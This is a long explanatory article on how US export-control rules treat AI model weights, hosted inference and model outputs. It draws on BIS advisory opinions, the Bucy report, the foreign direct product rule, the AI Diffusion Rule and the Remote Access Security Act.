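# Running an AI Model or Buying Its Outputs: Where Export and Access Rules Draw the Line

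## What does it take to run a model, and what does a buyer of its outputs receive?

An AI model is a computer program that turns a request into text, code, an image or an action. Most people use models that run on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, and they receive only the results. Other models are available as files that anyone can download and run. Some export rules restrict who may hold, host or run a model but let people buy what it produces, much as a state may forbid selling a factory abroad but allow selling its goods there. Whether these rules restrict a deal depends on where the model is located and who controls the computers it runs on.

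### Weights and chips

A modern model consists almost entirely of numbers called weights. These are the strengths of the connections between simple processing units in a network, and during training an algorithm adjusts them whenever the network makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The result is a set of files. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of six downloadable models, lists the largest at 758 gigabytes for 375 billion weights and the smallest at 2.2 gigabytes for 0.9 billion, or roughly two bytes per weight. The smallest would fit on a cheap memory stick and the largest on one ordinary hard drive.

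A model's weight files can't be used until someone loads them into the memory of specialised chips and passes requests through them, a process engineers call inference. Hosting or operating a model means holding its weights on computers one controls and running them there.

Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights. In the summer of 2026, *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) ranked it as the largest open-weight model to date, meaning the largest whose developer had put the weights online for download. Even with each weight compressed to about four bits, it needs roughly 1.56 terabytes of memory, according to *Kimi K3*, a page by the chip-rental company Thunder Compute. One user reported in *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* that one serving program ran the model on sixteen Nvidia H200 chips in two machines,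 with about 103 gigabytes of weights on each chip, but that another failed on the same hardware because of a memory bug. Someone with permission to download a model may therefore be unable to run it, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) pointed out when models were far smaller.

### One request, there and back

Suppose an engineer in São Paulo wants a model running on a provider's chips in Virginia to find a bug in some code. The engineer's program sends a request through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests between computers. *Claude Platform on AWS*, the documentation for the Claude models that Anthropic sells through Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives a sample request containing the model's name, a maximum length for the answer, and the message. A credential sent with the request identifies the account. The first data to cross the border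 is therefore the customer's own, and it enters the United States.

In Virginia, software checks the credential and splits the text into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) describes in detail the two phases that follow, prefill and decode. Nothing crosses the border during either phase. During prefill, the chips pass all the request's tokens through the weights and store intermediate results in a working memory called the KV cache. During decode, they compute the answer one token at a time, reading from the cache and adding to it at each step. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the exchange, so a long request ties up chip memory that the provider could have used for other customers.

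Software then turns the tokens back into readable text and can send each piece as soon as it is ready, as *Benchmarking KV-Cache Optimizations across Task Quality and System Performance for Long-Context Serving* (2026) describes. This is why answers tend to appear on screen a few words at a time. At this point the answer does leave the United States. The engineer can save and use it but does not receive a copy of the weights.

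The weights may have crossed a border earlier, though. To serve Europe from a European data centre, a provider must first put a copy of the weights there. The files then leave the United States once, at installation, and a European customer's questions may never leave Europe. The customer cannot tell from the answer where the model ran. Anthropic offers a setting that restricts the computation for each request to a chosen geography, and without it the provider chooses the location.

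### From owning the weights to buying a product

The same model can reach customers by several routes. The table puts them in order of how much the customer controls.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the requests | Who can cut off service | What the customer keeps afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own weights on own chips | Customer | Customer | Nobody from a distance | Weights, chips and outputs |
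| Own weights on rented chips | Customer, on someone else's machines | Customer; possibly the chip owner | Chip owner | Outputs, and the weights if the customer has a copy elsewhere |
| Copy that the customer's cloud company runs | Cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company; the developer through its contract | Outputs |
| Ordinary API access | Provider | Provider | Provider | Outputs |
| App or finished product built on a model | Provider | App's maker and, usually, the provider | Either of them, for an app | Whatever the customer has saved, or the product itself |

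A customer in the top row can keep running the model without anyone's continued cooperation. Once a developer has published weights, it cannot recall them. Websites can take the files down, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, but people who already have copies keep them and can pass them on. Holders can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and they can disable external safety tools, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls trivial for anyone with access to the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 License* (2026) grants permission, free of charge, to any person who obtains a copy. A licence can carry conditions, but if a licensee breaks them, the developer has a legal claim and no way to shut the model off.

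A tenant can run its own copy of a model's weights on chips that another company owns. The rental company Vast.ai, for instance, offers eight of Nvidia's B300 chips for running the Moonshot model described in *Kimi K3*. The tenant picks the software, can alter the weights, and decides what records to keep. The chip owner can end the rental and, because it controls the physical machine, may be able to see the tenant's data unless the tenant has protected it. But a tenant with a spare copy of the weights can load them on another company's chips the next day.

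The customer's control drops sharply in the third row, more than the usual description suggests. When a developer supplies a model for Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many developers, AWS copies it into special deployment accounts, one per developer in each region. According to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS owns and runs these accounts, and the developer can't access them or the logs of customers' prompts and answers. Customers send requests from their own cloud accounts, which don't hold a copy of the model. A cloud company might reserve a copy for one customer's traffic, but the customer would be buying only capacity. The deal would belong in the row above only if the customer could access and copy the model's files.

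AWS has to process a request to answer it, but what it stores depends on the model. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and may have people review them, because Anthropic makes such review a condition of access. Anthropic thus has some control over the service, although AWS runs it and does not pass the prompts and outputs on to Anthropic. For the older Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing.

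AWS customers can instead buy Claude through the Claude Platform on AWS, the fourth row of the table. They pay through AWS and log in with AWS credentials, and for workspaces created since 18 September 2026, the model runs on AWS infrastructure. But Anthropic operates the service and handles the prompts and answers, while AWS handles billing and identity data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* lists two differences between the offerings, who operates them and what features they have. A company can therefore own the infrastructure a model runs on and bill customers for its use without operating the model.

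With ordinary API access, the provider can watch accounts, limit the rate of requests, and change or withdraw the model. Researchers call this structured access, a term that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces to Shevlane. Anthropic used this kind of control in June 2026, when it restricted access for all users after the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two of its models, as Reddie (2026) recounts in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. The provider may also be a company that did not develop the model, as with NVIDIA's (2026) trial service for Kimi K3. A customer of that service falls in the fourth row, while someone who downloads the same model and runs it falls in the first or second.

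Two kinds of service complicate this row. Some providers let API customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further for their own purposes, but do not give them the resulting weights. And when the output is a series of actions, part of the work can run on the customer's side. Anthropic sells agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps and can work for up to six hours on its platform without user input. Customers can host the agent's sandbox, the closed-off environment in which it works, on their own machines, but they do not run the model itself.

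The app and the finished product at the bottom of the table differ in whether they still need the model. An app that calls a model every time its user presses a button stops working properly when the provider withdraws access, but accounting software that a model helped to write keeps running. The software's buyer may never learn that a model was involved.

### What an export rule can control

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of civilian and dual-use (both civilian and military) goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A licence is BIS's permission for a transaction that these rules would otherwise forbid.

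The EAR cover much more than they require a licence for. They apply to almost everything in the United States and to US-origin items wherever they are, with exceptions such as published information. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns readers not to assume that everything covered needs a licence. Under the Bureau's *General Prohibitions*, a person may go ahead without a licence unless a rule requires one.

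Whether a rule does so depends mainly on four questions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019): what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it, and what will they do with it? Each can be the basis of a control. BIS can list an item, such as a type of advanced chip, and require a licence to send it to certain destinations. It can list a user, so that a company needs a licence for goods that others in the same country can buy without one. It can also control a use, so that a shipment that needs no licence for office use needs one when the seller knows that the buyer designs missiles.

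The Bureau of Industry and Security also regulates conduct, which matters to anyone who sells a service. Without a licence, Americans may not perform a contract or service that they know will support certain weapons programmes or military-intelligence users, even if nothing subject to the EAR changes hands. This ban applies whether or not the seller hands over a model.

An export is ordinarily a shipment or transmission out of the country, but the EAR also recognises "deemed exports", which take place inside it. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Brazil. The rule does not apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports*. It is triggered by a "release", which means letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals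 controlled technology or source code (the human-readable form of a program), or exchanging such material in speech or writing. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives an example of how the treatment of identical technical information can depend on the recipient. The information might go to a Canadian in Canada without a licence, count as a deemed export if a South African in the United States receives it, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia.

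The engineer in São Paulo received an answer and never saw the weights. On a plain reading of these definitions, only the answer left the United States, and whether it needed a licence would depend on what it contained and who asked. Reddie describes such exchanges as "access to capability rather than possession of technology", and reports that US officials have increasingly considered whether access might itself be a transfer that matters.

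A regulator could easily classify the arrangements in the top and bottom rows of the table, but the possible tests conflict on the rows in between. If holding the weights makes a company an operator, then a company in Brazil that loads Kimi K3 onto rented chips in Virginia is one, and so is AWS when it runs Claude for Bedrock customers. If the test is control of the hardware, the owner of the rented chips could also count as an operator, although it may not know what its tenant is running. A test based on location would place the Brazilian company's model in the United States and leave open whether the company had imported anything. Any rule that restricts running a model but permits the sale of its outputs has to settle which of these arrangements count as operating a model and which count as buying from one.

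## Why would a rule treat a factory differently from its goods?

Governments distinguished factories from their products long before anyone sold AI outputs. During the détente of the early 1970s, American companies had more opportunities to sell technology to the Soviet bloc, and the Pentagon asked its advisory Defense Science Board which technologies most needed protection. A task force under J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, answered in the board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), better known as the Bucy report. The report ranked control of know-how above everything else.

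### Know-how before products

The task force's subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors each concluded that a country gains most by learning how to design and manufacture things. They ranked 17 ways of passing technology abroad. In all four industries, turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, scored high, while products sold without operating and maintenance data scored low. Their chart put such product sales in a group marked for decontrol. The task force conceded that the ranking was arbitrary. It rested on the judgement of practitioners, many of them from manufacturers that stood to gain from easier product sales, but the four subcommittees agreed closely.

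Part of the reasoning was that a government can't take back know-how, and the recipient can keep building on it. Selling a finished product transfers much less know-how. The task force found that engineers who took one apart could rarely learn how the maker currently designed and produced it, so officials could judge a sale by what the product itself let the buyer do. By that standard, a few products of direct military significance still needed control, as did "keystone" equipment, such as the one specialised machine that completes a production line whose other machines are all general-purpose.

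The task force also had a practical reason for the distinction. The export office received more than 200 licence applications a day and appeared to give a product sale the same emphasis as a deal that would teach the buyer to make the product. The task force wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly and spend their time on the remaining applications, and it accepted that some technology would leak as a result.

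Congress rewrote the export statutes three years later. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, the 1979 Act focused licensing more on dual-use technology that could contribute significantly to an adversary's military. The Act also required officials, for the first time, to consider whether the buyer could get the same thing from another country.

A model's weights don't fit neatly into the task force's categories. The task force ranked turnkey factories high because the seller took an active part in passing on know-how. Weights can be transferred without that help, and the files of Kimi K3 don't include instructions for how Moonshot AI trained it. In that respect, weights resemble processing equipment without know-how, which the task force placed in the middle of its ranking. But a buyer can copy weights overnight, and the task force had no category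 for equipment that could be duplicated so quickly.

### Goods that the rules control because of their factory

The foreign direct product rule instead brings goods from a foreign factory under US control because of the technology used to make them. Under BIS's *Part 734*, an item made abroad is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. A plant qualifies if just one of its essential machines, including testing equipment, is such a product. A chip can therefore fall under US rules even if it contains no American parts and has never been in the United States.

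The foreign direct product rule dates from 1959. *Out of Control*, a 2026 law comment, breaks it down into three tests: what the item is, what technology or equipment produced it, and who will receive it. The early versions used all three to limit the rule to sensitive goods. In 2020 BIS aimed a new version at foreign foundries, or contract chipmakers, that used US equipment to make chips to the specifications of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company (Technology's Legal Edge, *Commerce Department Targets Huawei with Additional Export Control Restrictions*, 2020). That version was narrow, but the one now in force for Huawei has no limit on the kind of goods. Akin Gump's *US Government Clarifies, Reorganizes and Renames Descriptions of How Foreign-Produced Items* (2022) counts four foreign direct product rules at the start of 2022, and the text of April 2026 has eleven.

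The hard-drive maker Seagate broke the rule by selling Huawei drives, which are ordinary goods that generally need no licence. Seagate had sent machines to Singapore, where they lawfully coated the disks inside the drives. The sale was still a violation because the machines were themselves the product of controlled technology. *Out of Control* uses the case to argue that the rules for blacklisted companies have lost their connection to national security and probably breach international law, or soon will. It accepts the narrower versions that target sensitive goods, and it rates the chances of a successful court challenge as low.

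The foreign direct product rule and the Bucy report both start from the premise that the technology matters more than any one product, though they lead to seemingly opposite policies. The Bucy report concluded that a state that keeps its know-how at home can loosen its controls on most goods. The foreign direct product rule addresses the case where the know-how or the machines have already gone abroad. The state can't recall them, but it can still try to control the goods made with them.

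For a time BIS applied this logic to AI. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations and added a foreign direct product rule for them, as *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes. The rule treated controlled chips in a foreign data centre as the plant and the weights produced there as the product. Weights were therefore the goods under this rule, although they are the factory when a customer buys a model's answers. The control did not extend to those answers. Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A year later GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found it still legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts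 Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Uranium and the plant that enriches it

Nuclear fuel is a clearer example of selling the product and withholding the plant. An enrichment plant raises the share of one isotope in uranium, by a few percentage points for most power reactors and by much more for a bomb. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the same plant can make either material with relatively small modifications. A country can generate electricity with purchased fuel, but buying an enrichment plant would also give it most of what it needs to make bomb material.

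Most countries with nuclear power buy their fuel abroad. But some worry that a supplier might cut them off for political reasons, and NTI points out that a government can use this worry to justify building its own enrichment plant. Refusing to sell plants can therefore increase demand for them, unless buyers trust the supply of fuel.

Fuel-supply assurances were meant to provide that trust. In September 2006 NTI offered $50 million from its adviser Warren Buffett for a reserve of low-enriched uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would own and operate, if the agency raised another $100 million (Arms Control Association, 2015). The White House's *International Atomic Energy Agency Low Enriched Uranium Bank* presented the reserve as an alternative to acquiring domestic enrichment capability. The IAEA's board approved a 90-tonne reserve in December 2010, according to Nuclear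 Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank begins operation*, and the first cylinders arrived in October 2019. Russia maintains a separate reserve at Angarsk, and Britain sponsored a supply guarantee.

The reserve is a last resort for countries that have lost their supply through exceptional circumstances. A country must also be in good standing on its non-proliferation obligations, as NTI notes, and the IAEA's Director General decides whether its request meets the board's criteria. These terms do little to reassure a government that expects to fall out with the agency, and nothing for one that wants the option of a bomb. It is hard to know whether the reserve has dissuaded any country from building its own plant, since a country that quietly drops the idea leaves little evidence of why.

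### Four reasons to sell the goods and keep the factory

A cautious seller of uranium fuel or the products in the Bucy report can stop supplying them, limit how much it supplies, and sometimes watch what the buyer does with them. The goods also don't reproduce themselves. A model's outputs have these properties to varying degrees.

Stopping supply is easier with a model than with fuel. A reactor can run for months on the fuel already in its core, but a customer whose API access ends gets no answer to the next request. The provider can't retrieve the answers it has already sent, though, and the threat of a cut-off is weaker when the customer has good alternatives. A company that loses access to an American model can rent chips and run Kimi K3, losing only the difference in quality. Customers who have seen a provider withdraw a model also have a reason to want weights of their own, just as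 nuclear fuel buyers who feared an embargo had a reason to want a plant. Each cut-off makes the supply look less dependable, which works against a government that would rather have foreigners buy outputs.

The protection a provider gets from limiting the volume of its outputs depends on what the buyer wants. A power station needs tonnes of fuel, and a company running a thousand agents to write software around the clock needs a large, continuing supply of outputs. Someone who wants one working way to break into a bank's network may need only one good answer, so a volume limit may not stop them.

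Sellers can monitor the use of model outputs more easily than the use of most goods. When American firms sold large computers to Communist countries, the terms sometimes required them to keep staff on site and submit detailed monthly accounts of how the buyer used the machine. The Defense Science Board task force doubted that such safeguards worked. The safeguards couldn't guarantee that anyone would detect a diversion to military use, and they required the seller to inform on its own customer. A model provider doesn't need staff on site, because customers send it their requests. But it sees only those requests and its own answers, not what customers do with the answers, and it may not know who is behind an account. It also has the same conflict of interest as the computer sellers, because it would be informing on its own customers.

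A buyer can't use a fuel rod to build an enrichment plant. Model weights are much easier to copy than any physical factory, so the case for withholding them is stronger than the case for withholding a plant. Answers are safer, but a customer who collects enough of them can use them to train a competing model, which engineers call distillation. Uranium poses a more limited version of this problem, because a state that already has an enrichment plant can feed purchased low-enriched uranium into it and start partway to weapons material. The task force based its finding that reverse engineering rarely works on jet engines and semiconductors, and it may not hold for models.

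### Where outputs stop behaving like goods

A regulator can't put "outputs" on a control list the way it lists a type of chip, because the same model will write a school essay for one customer and give chemical engineering advice to the next. It can list only certain kinds of content. An inspector can test a cylinder of uranium before it ships, but nobody can check a model's answer for listed content until a customer has asked for it and the model has produced it.

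Some of that content is instruction, and the Bucy report can support either side on how to treat it. The Defense Science Board task force wrote that technology passes most effectively between countries when the recipient asks for specific information, applies it, makes new findings and then asks for more, usually for several years. The task force had in mind engineers in long commercial relationships, but the description also fits someone working through a manufacturing problem with an AI model. Selling a translated contract looks like a product sale, which the task force would have let through. Months of detailed help with a jet-engine component look more like consulting, which it ranked as a far more effective means of transfer. It also warned that the name of a relationship is often misleading and that officials should look at how much know-how passes, so by its reasoning, calling a transaction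 a sale of outputs settles little.

US law already covers a case in which a file is nearly equivalent to the goods it produces. Despite the EAR's exception for published information, BIS still controls files posted online that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to produce a firearm or its frame. Anyone with the right machine can turn such a file into as many guns as they have material for. If a model can write manufacturing files on request, a company selling its outputs is selling something similar, whatever the files are for.

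Copying also weakens the seller's control. A reactor uses up its fuel, so its operator has to come back for more, but a customer can keep a model's answer indefinitely and send copies to many other people. Cutting that customer off then achieves little, and an approved buyer can supply someone the seller would have refused. People can resell physical goods too, but they have to give them up to do it.

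These differences make it hard to apply the task force's own test for products, which was what a product enables its user to do. An official could judge a computer or a machine tool on that basis by reading its specifications. For a model, the official would have to assess either everything it might produce, in advance, or each answer as it is sent. The first amounts to controlling the model, and the second requires someone who can read the messages between the model and its users.

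## Did US export law count online use of software as an export before 2026?

Starting in 2009, BIS said in three published advisory opinions that a customer abroad who used a program on an American server had not received an export of the program, because the program never left the server. In an advisory opinion, BIS tells one inquirer how the rules apply to stated facts. None of the three concerned AI models. They also interpreted the EAR as written, so they did not settle whether Congress had given BIS the power to write the rules differently.

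### The definitions behind the answer

The EAR cover commodities, software and technology, but not services. Software means programs fixed in a physical medium. Technology means information, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the current rules, it includes information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. A firm that runs a calculation for a foreign customer is therefore not exporting the calculation, though the result it sends back may be an export.

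US export rules treat object code, the form of a program that a machine executes, less strictly than source code. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definition, revealing controlled source code to a foreign visitor in the United States is a deemed export, but handing over object code is not. A Brazilian engineer could therefore run a controlled program on a company laptop in San Francisco without receiving an export, though taking the laptop home to Brazil would be an export. A customer who uses the program online receives even less than the engineer, because the customer never holds the program in either form.

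It isn't obvious how export law should classify a model's weights. They are numbers that a program reads, and a person could learn very little from them about how to build the model. But the model can't run without them, so they resemble information necessary for use. When BIS listed weights in 2025, it classified them as technology.

Since December 2024, one paragraph of the EAR has required the same authorisation for a software key that allows someone to use a program as for the program itself. Read literally, this could cover online use, because customers send a credential with each API request. But the paragraph treats keys as accompanying software or hardware that the exporter also ships, which suggests that its drafters had installed copies in mind.

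### Renting out a computer

In October 2008 an inquirer asked BIS about companies that let customers store data and run programs on networked machines but did not see which applications the customers ran. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider therefore had no duty to ask about customers' nationality.

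The provider still had some obligations. The ordinary export rules applied if it sent the customer controlled software to make the service work, or unpublished manuals and advice. National Law Review warned that some cloud platforms load software into the memory of the user's own computer to speed things up, so a provider could send software without much thought. Americans were still banned from knowingly serving certain weapons programmes, and being aware that this was highly probable counted as knowing. Treasury sanctions could also forbid a service that the EAR allowed.

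BIS had more trouble explaining who exported the results of a customer's computation. It reasoned that the user received the main benefit of taking the data out of the country, so the provider was not the exporter unless it acted as the user's agent. But a user abroad could not be the exporter either, because the EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States. In that case, the data seems to have left the country without anyone exporting it. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) describes BIS's reasoning as a bit at odds with normal export principles.

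The inquirer's fourth question concerned an existing restriction on remote use. A licence exception called APP let companies send certain computers abroad without an individual licence, on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not get access to them physically or "computationally". BIS held that the condition still applied to a cloud company that had received such a computer. It made an exception for services that drew on many machines at once, where nobody could tell which machine a given user had reached. So in 2009 BIS was already restricting remote use through conditions on hardware exports, although it held that the service itself fell outside the rules.

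### Using someone else's program

The second opinion, from January 2011, addressed whether a cloud company made a deemed export if a foreign network administrator on its staff could see customers' controlled files. BIS said it did not, because the company was not the exporter of the customer's data. Nixon Peabody (2011) observed that the opinions covered few scenarios and put the burden of compliance on the user. A manufacturer that stored controlled drawings in the cloud therefore had to consider where they went and who might read them. Hogan Lovells explained that saving them to a server abroad counted as an export.

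The third opinion is the closest to online use of AI, because the provider supplied the program as well as the computer. The inquirer described an online store whose customers used all of a program's features on the provider's server and never downloaded it, and asked whether certain foreign governments could use encryption software this way without a licence. A licence exception allowed companies to send the software to private users in most countries, but not to these governments.

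BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the agency's earlier reasoning. The user sends data to the server and gets processed data back, so there "may be export of technology" but no export of software. BIS therefore saw no basis for requiring a licence. The governments could use a program online that the provider could not have sent them under the exception.

The inquirer also learned that a company could use the exception to export the program to a private host in another country, so that the host could set up a storefront there. Installing the program abroad was an export, but the host would not be re-exporting it each time a foreign government used it.

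Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* called the underlying question metaphysical. A foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server uses it just as they would a downloaded copy, but BIS decided the matter by where the program's files were, regardless of what the user could do with the program. This test was at least easy for companies to apply. DeButts (2014) thought the third opinion completed the explanation of how providers could legally serve customers across borders. BIS's *Advisory Opinions*, the agency's list of selected letters, still included all three opinions in May 2026.

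The engineer in São Paulo who sends code to a model in Virginia looks a lot like a customer of the online store. The engineer sends data and gets processed data back, while the weights stay in Virginia. The provider has therefore not exported the model under the 2014 reasoning.

Two parts of the reasoning apply less well to AI models. A photo editor returns an altered version of the user's own picture, while a model can return technical information the user never had, so BIS's remark about a possible export of technology matters far more for a model. The 2009 account of who exports the results was also based on the assumption that the customer ran the application and the provider couldn't see it. A provider whose own model composes the answer looks much more like the sender. BIS had warned that any departure from the stated facts could change its conclusion.

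### A control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 gave model weights their own entry on BIS's control list, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Fine-tuning counted towards the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. BIS believed no existing model met the entry's criteria but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025).

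Besides published weights, the entry excluded some closed models. It did not cover a closed model built on published weights if the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. It also excluded closed models weaker than the best published one, since there was little point in withholding weights from someone who could download equally good ones. Under the rule, as copied in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an exporter would find the most capable published model, judged on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, and work out how many operations it would take to train a model that good. Closed models trained with fewer operations were not controlled. If the figure was 3 × 10²⁶, for example, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be excluded even though it exceeded the basic threshold. Each better published model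 could therefore free some closed models from the control.

Companies would have needed a licence to export the remaining weights to any country. BIS would have presumed denial unless the recipient and its ultimate parent were both headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. An exception would have let companies from these places receive the weights without a licence, and hold them in most other countries if the data centre met strict security requirements. An American company could have installed a controlled model in its own secured data centre in Brazil, but a Brazilian company asking for the same files would probably have been refused.

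The licence requirement did not stop the American company from selling the model's answers to Brazilians. It covered exports, re-exports and transfers of weights, and did not treat answering a request as any of these. BIS stated this most clearly in its conditions for data centres that wanted advance approval to receive advanced chips, where it wrote that API access to models and the rental of chips for inference "are not prohibited". They would become prohibited only if BIS put equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. This condition for approved data centres was not a general definition of an export, but it is consistent with the advisory opinions. BIS also left room for a future restriction without explaining what legal power it would use.

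Under the security conditions, the API was meant to prevent the weights from being extracted. Operators had to limit how fast information could flow out of any interface connected to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API. For a 758-gigabyte model, the size of the largest in the K2-Horizon family, extraction in six months would require an outward flow of about 48 kilobytes per second.

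BIS's stated reasons for the rule don't fit this design well. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS worried that a model could help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons by giving them protocols and troubleshooting advice. Both are outputs that a customer could in principle get through an API without holding the weights. The design makes more sense if BIS was counting on providers to refuse such requests, which they can't do once someone else has the weights.

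Companies never had to comply with the entry, because BIS abandoned the rule three days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. The formal rescission of November 2026 will remove the entry when it is published in the Federal Register. It had not been published by 18 November, according to WilmerHale.

### Training models for Chinese companies

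On 13 May 2025 BIS also published guidance on a different kind of remote use. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them in another country and train a model there. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) described itself as an update to the previous advisory opinions. It concerned training for companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, and it listed three activities that might need a licence:

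- sending advanced chips to a data centre that will use them for such training;
- putting chips that a data centre already has to this use;
- as an American, providing support or services for the training.

In each case the licence requirement depended on knowledge that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer did not by itself require a licence.

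BIS did not declare that renting out chips was an export. For chips already abroad, it relied on the EAR term "transfer (in-country)", which covers a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. A chip in Malaysia could therefore be transferred without leaving its rack if its owner began using it to train a model for a Chinese military-intelligence agency. The definition does not cover a chip in Virginia, so BIS would have to rely there on the limits on what Americans may do, which the 2009 opinion had preserved.

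The practical change was larger for foreign data centres. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* noted that earlier rules and guidance had referred only to American cloud providers. The new statement referred to foreign ones. BIS also warned that it could blacklist foreign companies for such training even if they had broken no rule. In separate advice, BIS told chip sellers that it was a warning sign if a cloud company could not confirm that its users were headquartered outside China. All of this concerned training, and the policy statement did not address the sale of a finished model's answers.

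### A bill to cover remote access

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would give the Commerce Department express power over online use of software. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access over a network to an item under US jurisdiction, from somewhere other than where the item is. Access counts only if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would add remote access to the 2018 statute alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Commerce could then require licences for remote access and penalise people who illegally provided or obtained it.

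If the bill became law, Commerce would have to write regulations and keep two congressional committees informed before it could restrict anyone, but it would not need the committees' approval.

Supporters in the House talked mostly about chips. Representative Bill Huizenga argued that a company that can't buy a chip shouldn't be able to rent it, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). But the bill's definition covers any item under US jurisdiction, which could include a hosted program or a model's weights. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that it covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the text applies to any foreign person. Someone who only receives a model's answers may not have "access" to its weights in the ordinary sense. The bill also refers to *use* of an item, which makes it easier to argue that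 such a customer is covered, because sending a request uses the model.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, and two senators from each party support a Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* reports that the House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and was still there in August. It had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

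Commerce has meanwhile acted without the bill, in a June 2026 letter requiring licences for access to two AI models and in the November rule on rented chips. Lawyers who doubt that Commerce had the power to do so cite the bill as evidence. Mayer Brown argues that the bill reflects legislators' judgment that BIS needed more authority to regulate remote access. On the House floor, the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, described remote access as a loophole that existing controls did not cover. WilmerHale adds that BIS itself had pressed for the bill, apparently because it believed it needed a change in the statute.

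But Congress sometimes passes a law to make an existing power explicit. Representative Gabe Amo, who managed the debate for the Democrats, said only that current law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. A legislator could vote for the bill for that reason and still believe that BIS could already act. An agency might also ask for express authority just to avoid a lawsuit. American courts are wary of drawing conclusions from a bill that only one chamber has passed.

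The regulations give this reply some support. In its introduction to the scope of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that the regulations show how far it has exercised its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. When BIS wrote in 2009 that computing capacity was "not subject to the EAR", it was describing its rules without addressing the limits of the statute. BIS also seems to have thought it could restrict remote access without a new law. In December 2023, the software industry group BSA understood that the agency was considering new restrictions on remote access to advanced chips and objected, citing the advisory opinions.

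Earlier restrictions on remote use don't settle the dispute, because BIS tied them to things it clearly could regulate. The 2009 licence exception set terms for exported computers, and the May 2025 statement relied on changes in the use of chips abroad and on the conduct of Americans. Neither required a foreign customer to have a licence just to send a request to a computer in the United States. BIS's lobbying for the bill is better evidence of a gap in the law than the House vote, since the agency knew how it had been reading its own statute. Still, the lobbying is stronger evidence that BIS doubted its power than that it lacked it.

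## Can a model's output itself be a controlled item?

A model's output can be a controlled item even when the model itself is not. Export rules on information depend on what the information enables someone to do, regardless of whether it came from an engineer, a blueprint or a model. This applies to both "technology" under the EAR and "technical data" under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's stricter rules for military items. The Law Reform Institute, which works on AI policy and export controls, made this argument in Just Security. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes the result as control "on a transaction-by-transaction basis", so one customer's answer may need a licence when another's doesn't.

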